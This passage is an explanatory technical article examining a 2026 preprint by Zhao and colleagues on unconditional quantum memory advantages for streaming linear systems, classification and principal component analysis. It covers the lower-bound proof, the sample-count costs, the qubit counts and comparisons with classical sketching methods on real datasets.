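It does not have to contain every weight, because most weights hardly affect the labels of classifiable reviews. Suppose the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and a review has at most s words and a margin of at least γ. Words with weights below γ/(2s) then contribute less than γ/2 in total, so leaving them out cannot change the sign. At most 4s²/γ² words can have larger weights. For s = 10 and γ = 0.1, that is 40,000 words, however large the vocabulary is.

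A short list of influential words would therefore also work as a classical model. Finding those words in a stream of samples is hard without keeping a running weight for every word. Zhao and colleagues proved that small classical machines fail at this step.

### The first principal component

Dimension reduction uses the same kind of data without labels. In a study of single cells, for example, a sample could be a cell's number i and its list xᵢ of gene activities. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, given by the vector w of length 1 that maximizes wᵀXᵀXw = ‖Xw‖². The machine has to estimate x′·w for a new sparse item x′, which reduces the item's D numbers to one.

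Standard principal component analysis first subtracts each feature's average, which turns most of the zeros in a sparse dataset into nonzero numbers. The preprint's definition does not include this step.

The principal component is the eigenvector of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalue. The spectral gap Δ is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, after scaling the data so that the largest is 1. In the example with four reviews, the gap is zero because the direction combining "superb" and "gripping" explains as much variation as the one combining "dull" and "slow", so there is no single principal component. Adding a fifth review containing only "superb" raises the gap to 0.23 and makes the "superb" and "gripping" direction the principal component.

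The machine also needs a guiding vector g, an initial guess that is easy to prepare as a quantum state. In the five-review example, the principal component has entries of 0.92 for "superb", 0.38 for "gripping" and zero for the other words, so a guess of "superb" alone has an overlap of 0.92 with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a prominent feature as the guess, or running a small principal component analysis on part of the data to find one. The guess also fixes the sign of w, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

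The machine starts from the guess and applies a polynomial of XᵀX that keeps the component with the largest eigenvalue and suppresses the others. Lin Lin and Yu Tong published this method in 2020 for finding the lowest-energy state of a physical system, which is the same problem with the sign of the matrix reversed. A smaller gap Δ requires a steeper polynomial, and a poorer guess requires more amplitude amplification. The method takes about 1/(qΔ) queries, where q is the overlap between the guess and the principal component. It also requires the value of the largest eigenvalue to within a quarter of the gap. The theorem meets this requirement by assuming that the data already have the right scale. An interferometric shadow then reads out the result, as in classification.

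Zhao and colleagues describe the quality of the guess with a number χ between 0 and 1, where the overlap is about 1/D^((1−χ)/2). A random guess has χ = 0. The table shows the effect of χ for a million features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Quality χ | Overlap with the principal component | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 1 | N |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1,000 N |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 N |

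The full memory advantage therefore requires a very good guess. With a weaker guess, the quantum machine needs more samples, and a classical machine given the same number of samples can work with less memory. The proven minimum for classical memory falls from nearly D to about D^χ.

### How restrictive the conditions are

Õ(N) hides factors that depend on s, κ, γ and Δ, which can matter more than N for an actual dataset. The next table shows how much the bound on the number of samples grows when one condition weakens, with the number of new items fixed and logarithms ignored.

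| Change | Linear equations | Classification | Dimension reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many nonzero entries per row or column (s) | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| Twice the condition number (κ) | 4 | 16 | – |
| Half the margin (γ) or half the allowed error (ε) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Half the spectral gap (Δ) | – | – | 4 |
| Half the overlap of the guiding vector | – | – | 4 |

The exponents are high because the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries. Halving the margin γ, for instance, requires four times as many copies of |w⟩, and therefore 16 times as many samples. For classification, the bound is roughly N·s⁷κ⁴/γ⁴ samples. With a million reviews, s = κ = 10 and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 10²¹ samples.

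Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds give impractically large sample counts for real datasets. They expect the true counts to be much lower, since a label can be right even when the estimate of the overlap is poor, but nobody has yet simulated the complete circuits to find out by how much.

Sparsity is probably the most demanding condition for text. A word that occurs in only 1% of a million reviews gives its column 10,000 nonzero entries, and 10,000⁷ is 10²⁸. Zhao and colleagues mention removing common words, but common words can be informative. Sparsity in both directions also limits how much the numbers of items and features can differ. If every review has at most s words and every word occurs in at most s reviews, neither number can be more than s times the other.

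Conditioning is easier to control in classification. Once the data are scaled correctly, κ is at most √(1 + 1/λ), so choosing λ = 0.01 keeps κ to about 10 at most. In real datasets, often only a few large singular values matter, and regularization suppresses the long tail of small ones. If λ is too large, the classifier also discards useful information, and the loss may no longer meet the 99% condition.

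There is no such choice with linear equations, because changing the matrix changes the problem. If every station in a chain of 1,000 supplies local users, as in the two-station example, κ is below 5. If only the two end stations do, κ is about 400,000, and the bound on the number of samples is billions of times larger.

A dataset can still qualify when some new items fail the margin condition. But if a million words all had weights of similar size, a ten-word review could have a margin of at most 0.01, and this limit would shrink as the vocabulary grew. The reviews that can be classified therefore have to contain words with unusually large weights.

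The gap condition is milder. Zhao and colleagues point out that the gap does not shrink as the dataset grows if the eigenvalues follow a power law, as they often do in real data. For example, Δ is 0.5 if the second eigenvalue is half the first. When several directions are nearly tied, the algorithm returns a mixture of them, which explains almost as much variation as the best one.

According to *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026), a main limitation is that the advantage requires a list of features too long to fit easily in memory, not just a large training set. A million weights, for example, take only 4 megabytes, so they fit easily.

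Zhao and colleagues defend their result by pointing out that their algorithms work on every dataset that meets the conditions, unlike earlier learning algorithms for tasks built around a hard problem such as factoring. They use specially constructed data only to prove that the task is hard for classical computers, and any classical method that works under the same conditions would have to handle those data too.

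## Why small classical machines cannot match it

To prove that small classical machines fail, Zhao and colleagues had to find data that no program with too little memory can handle. They started with a question about a hidden list of bits that a quantum computer can answer with few look-ups but a classical computer needs very many to answer. They spread the list over a stream of samples so that each classical look-up uses memory, and then converted the stream into the three practical tasks.

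### A hidden list in two halves

In the basic task, called noisy oracle property estimation, a hidden list assigns a bit to each of N items, and the machine must decide whether the list has a certain property. Each hidden bit is split into two halves, which are strings of b bits, and the samples never contain the hidden bit itself. To recover it, the machine multiplies the halves position by position and takes the parity of the results. For example, the halves 101 and 110 give the products 1, 0 and 0, so the hidden bit is 1. The halves 101 and 111 give 1, 0 and 1, so it is 0.

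One half of the string alone gives almost no information about the bit. If the first half is 101, four of the eight possible second halves make the bit 0 and the other four make it 1. A half determines the bit only if it is all zeros, which almost never happens with long strings.

Each sample contains the number of a random item, one of its two halves and a label for which half it is. For N samples in a row, the stream contains only first halves or only second halves. A coin toss then decides which kind comes next. A machine with a large memory can store one half of every item until the other halves arrive. When the stream switches, a small machine can have only a few halves, or some summary of them, in memory.

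A stream of M samples has at most about M/N switches, and at each one the memory holds S bits. The machine can therefore carry at most S·M/N bits of information across all the switches. If the property takes Q_C classical look-ups to determine, the machine needs at least about that much information, so

MS ≥ Ω(N·Q_C).

Suppose there are a million items, the property takes 100,000 look-ups and the machine gets 10 million samples. The stream then has about ten blocks, so the machine needs at least about 10,000 bits of memory, ignoring constants.

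Earlier lower bounds made the task hard by putting all the data before the questions, whereas nobody chooses the order of this stream to make the task hard. But the samples are not independent, because the same kind of half arrives for N samples in a row. The full theorem gives MS ≥ Ω(Q_C·T·b), where T is the number of samples in a block. If a coin toss chose the half separately for every sample, T would be 1, and the bound for a million items would be a million times weaker. So this proof does not establish a large memory gap for fully independent samples.

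### Why cleverer storage does not help

The argument so far assumes that memory stores facts about single items, but a machine could instead store parities of many halves, or something harder to describe. To show that this would not help, Zhao and colleagues adapted a method from communication complexity that Arkadev Chattopadhyay and colleagues published in 2021. It converts any learning program with a small memory into a procedure that needs few look-ups.

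The procedure can look up entries in the hidden list, but each look-up is counted. It first generates random halves for all the items, without checking the list, and feeds them to the learning program as samples. Because one half contains so little information about the hidden bit, these fake samples are statistically almost the same as real ones.

At each switch, the procedure examines the S bits in the program's memory and rules out the invented halves that could not have led to them. If the remaining possibilities make an item's half too predictable, the procedure looks up that item's true bit and restricts the other half to match. Otherwise, a mismatch with the hidden list could later affect the program's answer.

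Making one half predictable takes a fixed fraction of b bits of information, and the memory holds only S bits. Up to constants, the procedure therefore makes at most S/b look-ups per switch, or MS/(Nb) in total. It then returns the program's answer, which is correct almost as often as it would be with real data. Since no procedure can determine the property with fewer than Q_C look-ups, MS/(Nb) must be at least about Q_C.

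The proof allows for a very powerful classical machine. It describes the machine as a chart with up to 2^S memory states after each sample, and an arrow from each state for every possible next sample. The arrows can be arbitrary, so the proof sets no limit on the calculation done between samples or the scratch memory used for it. The chart can also contain unlimited precomputed information, as long as that information does not depend on the hidden list.

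### From queries to memory

A quantum machine that makes Q queries needs on the order of NQ² samples. If the classical machine gets the same number, the bound becomes

S ≥ Ω(Q_C/Q²).

A quadratic saving in queries, like the one Grover's search gives, is therefore not enough. Zhao and colleagues use a problem called Forrelation, which has a far larger gap between quantum and classical query counts.

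The simplest version of Forrelation measures how closely one list of N signs, each +1 or −1, matches the Fourier transform of another such list. The transform here is the Hadamard transform, which adds up the entries of a list with different patterns of plus and minus signs. For example, the transform of (1, 1, 1, −1), suitably scaled, is the same list again. The Forrelation of this list with itself is therefore 1, the largest possible value, while its Forrelation with (1, 1, −1, 1) is 0.

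A quantum computer starts with an equal superposition of all positions and applies the phase oracle for the first list. It then applies the Hadamard transform, which takes only one gate per qubit, followed by the phase oracle for the second list and another Hadamard transform. The amplitude of the all-zeros state is now the Forrelation of the two lists. This takes two queries, however long the lists are. The calculation is much harder for a classical computer because each entry of the transform depends on the whole list.

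With two lists, the classical computer needs about √N look-ups. The proof raises this number by using K lists, with a transform between each list and the next. Nikhil Bansal and Makrand Sinha showed in 2021 that a classical computer then needs about N^(1−1/K) look-ups, while the number of quantum queries depends only on K. The next table compares this problem with two others, ignoring constants and logarithms.

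| Problem | Quantum queries | Classical look-ups | Memory bound | Bound at N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic saving | N^0.5 | N | constant | 1 |
| Slightly better than quadratic | N^0.49 | N | N^0.02 | 1.7 |
| Forrelation with enough lists | constant | N^0.99 | N^0.99 | 760 billion |

The second row counts as an exponential advantage if the quantum machine needs only poly(log N) qubits, because N^0.02 eventually outgrows every power of log N. But at a trillion items, the bound is less than 2. If the quantum machine needed (log N)² qubits, the bound would exceed that only when N is above about 10³⁰⁰.

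The Forrelation row leaves out large constants. In the proof for dimension reduction, an exponent of 0.99 requires K = 101 lists, even with a guiding vector of the highest quality. The quantum computer must then distinguish Forrelation values of at least 2^(−505) from values of at most half that. The proof's bound on the number of queries, K·2^(10K), is about 10³⁰⁶, which counts as a constant because it does not depend on N. With two lists, the same formula gives about 2 million queries, but the number of classical look-ups then grows only as √N.

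The constants on the classical side are large too. For a million items, the proof uses halves of about 811,000 bits each. Suppose the property required all million look-ups and the machine received two billion samples, enough for one sketched query with an error of 0.01. The proof would then show only that a classical machine needs at least about 28,000 bits of memory, far less than a single sample contains. The true minimum could be much higher, but the theorem gives no useful threshold for a dataset of that size.

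### Writing the problem as a linear system

Forrelation has little practical use. To connect it with practical tasks, Zhao and colleagues wrote a quantum circuit that recovers the hidden bits and solves the problem. They then showed how to build a linear system, a classification dataset or a principal-component dataset whose answer reveals the circuit's output.

The circuit combines the two halves of an item one bit at a time, so it needs only slightly more than log N qubits. This takes more gates than loading the halves whole, but each additional qubit would double the number of equations in the final system. If the circuit held a whole half at once, it would need more than 40,000 log N qubits, and the system would have more than N^40,000 equations. The bound would then be useless, because a memory of about N would be tiny compared with the size of the system.

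The linear system contains the full history of the computation, an idea that goes back to Harrow and colleagues. A clock with 3T ticks controls a circuit of T gates. The circuit runs during the first T ticks, nothing happens during the next T, and the last T ticks undo the computation. If U is the operation that advances the clock by one tick, the main part of the matrix is

I − e^(−1/T)·U.

The matrix's inverse is an infinite sum, just as 1/(1 − z) equals 1 + z + z² and so on. Solving the system therefore adds up the circuit's state at every tick, with slowly decreasing weights. The middle third of the clock contains T copies of the final state.

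The quadratic form the machine must estimate measures how much of the solution lies in this middle third with an output of 0. Its value is about 0.117 if the circuit outputs 0 and about zero if it outputs 1, so an estimate with an error below about 0.05 is enough to tell the two apart. The matrix also satisfies the theorem's conditions, because each row has few nonzero entries and the condition number is at most 4T, where T grows only as a power of log N.

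Most entries of the matrix are the same for every hidden list. Each of the others is a sign determined by one bit in one half of the list. A classical machine can therefore convert each sample of a half into a sample of the matrix without remembering earlier samples. If a small classical machine could solve every such linear system, it could also solve Forrelation from the original stream, which the memory bound rules out.

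### Writing it as reviews or cell measurements

The linear system needs a right-hand side that is zero except in the rows that represent the start of the computation, but in classification the right-hand side consists of labels, which must be +1 or −1. Zhao and colleagues solve this by putting two copies of the matrix in the dataset. All labels in the first copy are +1. Labels in the second copy are −1, except in the starting rows, where they are also +1.

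The new item to classify has only four nonzero entries, and its score is the sum of the scores from the two copies. The labels +1 and −1 cancel everywhere except at the start. The score is positive if the circuit outputs 0 and negative if it outputs 1. The margin shrinks only as a power of T, so the item still counts as classifiable.

For dimension reduction, the dataset's principal component is an equal mixture of the circuit's states at ticks 0 to T. The guiding vector is the starting state, whose overlap with this mixture is 1/√(T+1). The new item corresponds to the final state in which every qubit is 0. For T = 99, its one-dimensional value is more than 0.099 if the answer is 0 and at most 0.005 if the answer is 1.

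### Why changing data require so many samples

In a static task, a classical machine can make up for a small memory by using more samples. The dynamic tasks largely remove this option. New data arrive before a small machine has learned enough from the old data, and the next dataset is almost useless for finishing that learning.

The hard datasets for this proof each contain about (log N)² separate Forrelation problems, and the correct answer for a dataset is the parity of all their answers. The stream switches at random between the problems and between their first and second halves. Each new dataset contains new problems, but the parity of their answers stays the same.

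Suppose a machine with too little memory can solve one problem with a probability of at most 5/6. For two independent problems, the parity is correct if both answers are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 25/36 + 1/36, or about 72%. With ten problems, it is 50.9%. For L problems, the probability is at most

1/2 + (2/3)^L/2.

For N = 1,000,000, there are 398 problems, and the advantage over guessing is about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹.

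The machine can combine information from many datasets, but each adds at most a tiny advantage. In this example, it needs about 4 × 10⁶⁹ datasets to reach a success probability of 2/3. In general, the number of datasets needed grows as N^(Ω(log N)), faster than any fixed power of N.

This calculation requires the problems to be independent, but the machine may mix information about all of them in its memory. To address this, Zhao and colleagues imagined a game among L players, each holding the samples for one problem. The players take turns running the machine on their samples and writing the machine's memory on a shared board. Zhao and colleagues proved that the players' data remain independent given everything on the board, so the small advantages multiply. They call the result a learning XOR lemma, after the logical operation that computes parity. An earlier lemma by Sepehr Assadi and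 Vishvajeet N covered problems that arrive one after another, while here the samples from different problems are interleaved at random.

Every message on the board has to count as memory in the proof, which weakens the bound. For dimension reduction, the bound falls from about D^χ to D^(2χ−1), where D is the number of features and χ is the quality of the guiding vector. With a million features and χ = 0.75, it drops from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. At χ = 0.5, the dynamic theorem no longer gives a useful bound.

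The quantum machine can solve all L problems from one dataset if the dataset lasts for Õ(N) samples. It solves them one at a time and keeps their running parity in one qubit.

Film reviews change much less abruptly than the hard datasets, in which only the parity carries over. If reviewers gradually adopt new words, most of what a classical machine learned last month is still useful. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a small classical machine could keep up with ordinary changes in language.

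### What "unconditional" and "unlimited time" mean

The memory bound comes from counting information rather than computational steps, so the theorem holds without any conjecture about which problems are hard for classical computers.

"Unlimited time" means unlimited computation on the samples the machine receives, but the number of samples is still limited. The next table shows how the bound for the Forrelation data changes with the number of samples, assuming a million items and about a million classical look-ups, and ignoring constants and logarithms.

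| Samples | Lower bound on classical memory |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 10¹² | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with poly(log N) memory can solve these static problems with Õ(N²) samples. The static theorem therefore does not prove that a small classical machine with more samples would need superpolynomial time.

For general static linear systems, the known classical methods that use so little memory are much slower. One method approximates the inverse of A by a polynomial in A and calculates the powers of A by repeated halving, as in the simulation behind Watrous's limit. It saves memory by looking up the same entries many times.

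Each look-up in the stream takes about N samples. For simple quadratic forms, the total time and number of samples grow as N^(O(log log N)). For a million unknowns, that is about 10²⁶ if the constant in the exponent is 1. Without the condition on κ, the best method of this kind takes N^(O(log N)), or about 10¹²⁰ under the same assumption. Such a machine would eventually solve the problem, but not in a practical time.

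Zhao and colleagues know of no classical algorithm that solves general linear systems in polynomial time with O(N^0.99) memory. Such an algorithm, if its accuracy guarantees were strong enough, would also solve the long-studied problem of deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another, within the same limits. This is evidence, but not proof, of a time advantage in static tasks. The systems in the theorem are sparse and well conditioned, so they could be easier to solve than linear systems in general.

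### Specially constructed data and ordinary data

Real film reviews do not encode Forrelation problems. Zhao and colleagues reply that any classical algorithm with the same guarantee as theirs must handle such data too. This is a good answer for comparing general-purpose algorithms, but someone who wants to classify film reviews needs only an algorithm that works on those. That algorithm can use regularities in language, and failing on data that encode Forrelation problems would not matter in practice.

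The hard data also differ from reviews in that a single half gives almost no information about the answer, so the machine has to combine samples from different blocks. In reviews, the word "superb" usually indicates a positive label, so a small classical machine may be able to keep a running count for such words and ignore most others. How well this works depends on the dataset, and the lower bound does not apply to such data.

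The proof also shows that small machines fail on average over hidden lists drawn at random from a suitable family, so the hard examples are not isolated exceptions. To extend this to ordinary data, researchers would need a realistic mathematical model of those data and a proof that small machines fail on it too.

### A possible return for dequantized problems

Based on the formula S ≥ Ω(Q_C/Q²), Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantum computers might still save memory on dequantized problems such as recommendation systems, but they do not prove it.

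In linear algebra, the fourth-power gap means that a the classical algorithm needs ρ⁴ queries where the quantum one needs ρ, and the formula then gives a memory bound of about ρ². That bound can be exponentially larger than the quantum machine's memory only if ρ grows as a power of the size of the data. But Tang's recommendation algorithm assumes that customers fall into a small number of types. With 100 important patterns of taste, ρ is about 10 and the bound is only about 100, ignoring constants.

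Loading the data is also a problem. The formula assumes that the quantum machine can build its queries from about Nρ² samples, where N is the number of entries. But the matrices used to prove the fourth-power gap are dense, with about ρ² entries in each row, and the general method for building a block encoding needs samples in proportion to the fifth power of the entries per row, or ρ¹⁰. That would more than cancel the saving, so a memory advantage for these problems would require a better way to load dense matrices, or different hard examples.

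### Testing quantum mechanics

Zhao and colleagues argue that an experiment on their result would be a fundamental test of quantum mechanics. Physicists have tested quantum theory mostly on systems that need far fewer amplitudes than 60 qubits do. If a small device solved a task that provably requires an enormous classical memory, no classical description with less memory could explain its success. Because the bound is unconditional, a new algorithm couldn't later provide such an explanation.

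The 2026 paper compares a test of quantum memory savings with Bell tests, which measure correlations between separated particles. Bell tests rule out a whole class of theories in which particles have predetermined properties and no influence travels faster than light. A memory test would exclude less, because a classical system with enough memory can reproduce everything the qubits do. It could rule out only classical explanations that use less than a certain amount of memory.

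The experiment would also have to use data for which the lower bound holds, because a small classical machine might match good results on other data, such as film reviews. The dataset would have to be large enough for the proven bound to exceed any classical memory that could influence the result. Ordinary control electronics can store billions of bits, so the researchers would have to show that this memory held no information about earlier samples. The 2025 trapped-ion experiment by Kretschmer and colleagues was a small test of this kind.

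A failed experiment would be harder to interpret, because errors in the gates or in the error correction could ruin the result even if quantum mechanics were exactly right. Physicists would have reason to doubt the theory only if the experiment still failed after they had ruled out such errors.

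## The real-data tests behind the figure of 60 logical qubits

The lower bound does not cover ordinary data such as film reviews, so Zhao and colleagues studied such data separately. They compared how much memory different methods need to reach the same accuracy on four public datasets. This comparison produced both the saving of four to six orders of magnitude and the figure of fewer than 60 logical qubits.

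| Dataset | Items | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 50,000 film reviews | about 100,000 words | positive or negative |
| PBMC68k | about 68,000 human blood cells | activity of more than 30,000 genes | types of cell |
| 20 Newsgroups | about 19,000 posts from online discussion groups | more than 100,000 words | 20 topics |
| Dorothea | 1,150 chemical compounds | 100,000 yes-or-no properties | binds to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, or not |

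In the two text datasets, each feature's value is a TF-IDF weight. This weight rises with the number of times a word occurs in a text and falls with the number of texts that contain the word. The features exclude very common English words, such as "the".

The first task is classification with a least-squares support vector machine. The accuracy comes from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. PBMC68k and 20 Newsgroups have more than two classes, so their results are averages over 100 random pairs of classes.

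The second task is to find the first principal component of the whole dataset. A method's score is the share of variation that its direction explains, relative to the share that the true principal component explains.

### An exact solution in place of a quantum circuit

Since nobody ran or simulated the quantum circuits, Zhao and colleagues used the accuracy of the exact solution as the quantum machine's terminal performance, meaning the accuracy it reaches with enough samples and time. A classical machine with enough memory has the same accuracy by construction, so the tests compare only the memory each method needs to reach that accuracy.

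The results on real data did not come from a numerical simulation of the quantum algorithm, although the April newsletter *quantum advantage on classical data* describes the results that way. Its description is correct for the separate checks on how the error of a sketched query falls as the number of samples grows.

It is therefore unknown how accurate the quantum machine would be with a realistic number of samples. Markidis studied this for a much smaller problem, in which the computer must match each of 32 artificial DNA sequences with another descended from the same parent. It compares how often each four-letter fragment occurs, and the sequences contain 16,288 fragments in all. With one query, the computer found the right match 99% of the time using 8,192 random samples. With two, four or eight queries, it found the right match 81% to 83% of the time using the same total number of samples,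 and more than 98% of the time using twice as many.

At that point the estimated similarities still contained errors, but a match only requires the right sequence to score highest. A film review could likewise get the right label long before the queries are precise. But the DNA task is easy because the sequences come from only four unrelated parents. Markidis also calculated the quantum states exactly on a classical computer.

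### Counting the qubits

For classification, the number of logical qubits is

2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 3,

where N is the number of items, D the number of features and s the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The machine also stores one classical number, a running average of its measurement results.

The first term is the number of qubits in two registers, one for a row number and one for a column number. The data matrix has N rows, and regularization adds D more. The algorithm also needs a symmetric matrix, which brings the total to N + 2D rows and as many columns. The second term is the number of qubits in a register that holds the position of a nonzero entry within its row. Two of the last three qubits are for the quantum singular value transformation and one is for the Hadamard test. Sketching the labels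 needs no more qubits because it can reuse these.

For IMdb, the values are roughly N = 50,000, D = 100,000 and s = 30,000. Then N + 2D = 250,000, which is just below 2¹⁸, so each of the two large registers needs 18 qubits. The third needs 15, because s + 1 = 30,001 is just below 2¹⁵. The total is 36 + 15 + 3 = 54 logical qubits.

In this example, one word occurs in 30,000 of the 50,000 reviews, so the data are far less sparse than the theorems assume. This greatly increases the number of samples needed but hardly affects the qubit count. Even if a word occurred in every review, the machine would need only 55 qubits. Discarding features would also save few qubits, since the machine would still need 50 with 1,000 words instead of 100,000.

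The formula for the principal component has N + D instead of N + 2D and s instead of s + 1, because there is no regularization. With the same round figures, it also gives 54.

### How large the saving is

Classical sparse-matrix methods keep the whole dataset in memory, so Zhao and colleagues counted one stored number for every nonzero entry. They did the same for quantum algorithms that use QRAM. Streaming methods discard the data but keep a weight for each of the D features, so for these they counted D numbers. According to *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026), a follow-up paper from November, the results suggest a memory saving of six orders of magnitude over sparse-matrix and QRAM methods and four over the tested streaming methods.

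A rough calculation supports the first figure. If each cell in PBMC68k has about 500 active genes, the dataset has 34 million nonzero entries, about 600,000 times the quantum machine's combined total of roughly 55 qubits and stored numbers. For IMDb, 100 different words per review would give 5 million entries and a ratio of about 90,000.

The second figure is harder to reproduce. A streaming method that stores one number for each of 100,000 words can reach the exact solution. That is about 1,800 times 55, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than to four. A ratio of 10,000 would require about 550,000 features, more than any of the four datasets has.

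Some streaming methods also store fewer numbers than there are features. Zhao and colleagues report that the ones they tested need more than 10,000 numbers to match the quantum method's accuracy on IMDb, PBMC68k and 20 Newsgroups, and more than 2,000 on Dorothea. For IMDb, the saving over streaming methods is therefore a factor of between about 180 and 1,800.

These ratios count one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. A stored number usually takes 32 bits, so counting in bits would make the quantum machine's saving about 20 times larger. The comparison would then be between 54 qubits plus one 32-bit number and at least 320,000 classical bits.

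Counting physical qubits instead of logical ones reduces the saving. At 200 physical qubits per logical qubit, the machine would need 10,800 physical qubits. The best streaming methods must store more than 10,000 numbers, which is about the same size, so the saving over them could disappear. A saving over sparse-matrix methods would remain.

The classical memory is tiny in absolute terms. At four bytes each, 10,000 numbers take 40 kilobytes and 100,000 take 400 kilobytes. The 34 million nonzero entries take about 140 megabytes, plus some space for their positions, and any modern phone can hold that. Memory would become a constraint only for much larger datasets. The next table applies the classification formula to such datasets, with s fixed at 30,000.

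| Items and features (N = D) | Logical qubits | One stored number per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 56 | 400 kilobytes |
| 10⁹ | 82 | 4 gigabytes |
| 10¹² | 102 | 4 terabytes |

The saving becomes impressive in the last two rows, but the quantum machine would also have to process far more samples. None of the tests comes near the sizes in those rows.

### Streaming methods that shrink the feature list

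The simplest way for a classical machine to save memory is feature hashing. It assigns each feature at random to one of a smaller number of buckets and adds up the values in each bucket, with a scale factor that depends on the bucket's size. With 100,000 words and 10,000 buckets, each bucket holds ten words on average. The machine then needs only one weight per bucket, and it can recompute the assignment from a short random seed instead of storing it. However, "superb" and "dull" may end up in the same bucket and have to share a weight.

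In the five-review example from dimension reduction, the true principal component has entries of 0.92 for "superb" and 0.38 for "gripping". If hashing puts these two words in one bucket and "dull" and "slow" in another, the best direction gives "superb" and "gripping" equal weight and explains 88% as much variation as the true component.

A sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform is similar, but it gives each feature a random plus or minus sign and can spread it over several buckets. Zhao and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight buckets per feature on IMDb and PBMC68k. For classification, the results stayed within one percentage point of feature hashing at every machine size. For dimension reduction, using more than one bucket often made the result worse, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Keeping only a random subset of the features worked poorly for classification, with losses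 of up to 19 points on IMDb and 27 on PBMC68k.

All of these methods compress the features without regard to the data. Adaptive methods instead try to find the important features during training and store their weights exactly. The tests included two of them, AWM-Sketch (Active-Set Weight-Median Sketch) and MISSION.

With room for 10,000 numbers, AWM-Sketch tracks 2,500 words exactly, which takes 5,000 numbers because it stores an index and a weight for each word. The remaining 5,000 numbers serve as counters shared by the other 97,500 words, about 20 words to a counter. When the estimated weight of one of these words grows large enough, it replaces the least important of the 2,500.

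MISSION also keeps an exact list of 2,500 words at this size. It uses the remaining memory for three arrays of counters and estimates a word's weight as the median of three values, one from each array, so a collision in one array does little harm. But MISSION uses only the words on its exact list to make predictions, while AWM-Sketch uses all words.

| Dataset | AWM-Sketch compared with feature hashing | MISSION compared with feature hashing |
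|---|---|---|
| IMDb | up to 6.9 points better | never better |
| PBMC68k | up to 2.0 points better | at most 0.6 points better |
| 20 Newsgroups | up to 4.1 points better | never better |
| Dorothea | within 0.5 points above 4,000 stored numbers | at most 0.6 points better |

AWM-Sketch helped most at medium sizes, where collisions reduce accuracy the most. At the largest sizes, its advantage shrank to 0.2 points or less, because feature hashing was already close to the full solution. Neither adaptive method matched the quantum accuracy with fewer than the 10,000 or 2,000 numbers given above.

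Zhao and colleagues gave feature hashing the exact best weights for its buckets, as if training had finished perfectly, which favored it in the comparison. In the examples they trained step by step, its accuracy settled within 2% of that ideal after tens of passes through the data. More training would not remove the remaining gap to the quantum result, because that gap comes from words sharing buckets.

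The adaptive methods had to learn their weights through training. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, was chosen once per dataset on the problem with all features. Using a single rate makes it easier to isolate the effect of memory, but tuning each method separately might have improved the adaptive results. The original description of MISSION also does not specify how to divide memory between the exact list and the counters, so the even split used in the tests may not be the best one.

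Dorothea is unusual because its training set has only 920 compounds for 100,000 features. With fewer than about 1,000 stored numbers, step-by-step training failed for every method. But because there are so few compounds, a classical machine could store the classifier as one coefficient per compound instead of one weight per feature. This would take only 920 numbers plus working space, though it would require many more passes through the data. The tests did not include this approach.

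### One review at a time

The quantum machine in these tests labels one review at a time, so it would have to repeat its whole procedure 50,000 times to label all the IMDb reviews, as cross-validation requires. A classical streaming method can use the same weights for every review in a test set.

Zhao and colleagues set every method the same task, so the classical methods did not have to produce a reusable model either, but all the streaming methods they tested build one. A classical method designed for one known review could store information about just the words in that review.

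Naive Bayes, a standard method for classifying text, scores a review by how often each of its words occurs in positive and in negative reviews. If the review is available in advance and has 100 different words, the method needs about 200 counters and a few totals, far fewer than 10,000 numbers. Naive Bayes is usually less accurate than a support vector machine, so it might not match the quantum result. It would still be a useful comparison, especially as the quantum machine also needs the review in advance.

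*Quantum advantage on classical data* raised the broader objection in April that machine-learning methods in practice have to compete with tuned, task-specific ones. Two methods added to the comparison later, AWM-Sketch and MISSION, only partly answer this objection because they are also general-purpose.

### Memory outside the machine

The quantum and classical streaming counts both exclude the sample the machine is reading and the source that supplies it. Markidis argues that the total resources for the complete system should include the source's storage, as a separate item, and the resources needed to prepare the data.

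For these four datasets, the source has to store all the data and sample from it repeatedly, because the quantum machine needs many more samples than there are reviews. The classical streaming methods also make repeated passes, but far fewer.

Preparing the text takes memory too. A word's TF-IDF weight depends on how many reviews contain it, so computing it exactly requires a count for every word. For IMDb, that is about 100,000 numbers, as many as a streaming method needs to store the full list of weights. The tests give every method the finished TF-IDF weights as input. If the same computer had to calculate them, the quantum machine would lose most of its memory saving over streaming methods.

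This way of counting suits a source that keeps producing new data in a usable form. On Quantum Frontiers, Zhao cites the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data per hour. Researchers lack the storage to keep more than perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. A quantum machine could in principle use each event as it arrives, but nobody has yet worked out how many qubits or samples a specific task of this kind would need.

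### Why the proven lower bound does not apply

The theorem for static tasks assumes that the quantum and classical machines get the same number of samples, but in the tests every method gets as many as it needs to reach its final performance. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classical method that matches the quantum accuracy on IMDb while storing a few hundred numbers.

The tests also limit running time. Zhao and colleagues exclude a classical algorithm that needs very little memory, because it takes superpolynomial time. "Enough time" here therefore means polynomial time.

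The first version of the paper called one number per feature a "conservative lower bound" on the memory of streaming methods, which a reader could easily mistake for a limit on every classical machine. The current version calls it a conservative estimate for these algorithms, which store a weight for each feature. It also says that the estimate does not come from any of the theoretical lower bounds in the literature, because those concern the worst case.

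### What changed after April 2026

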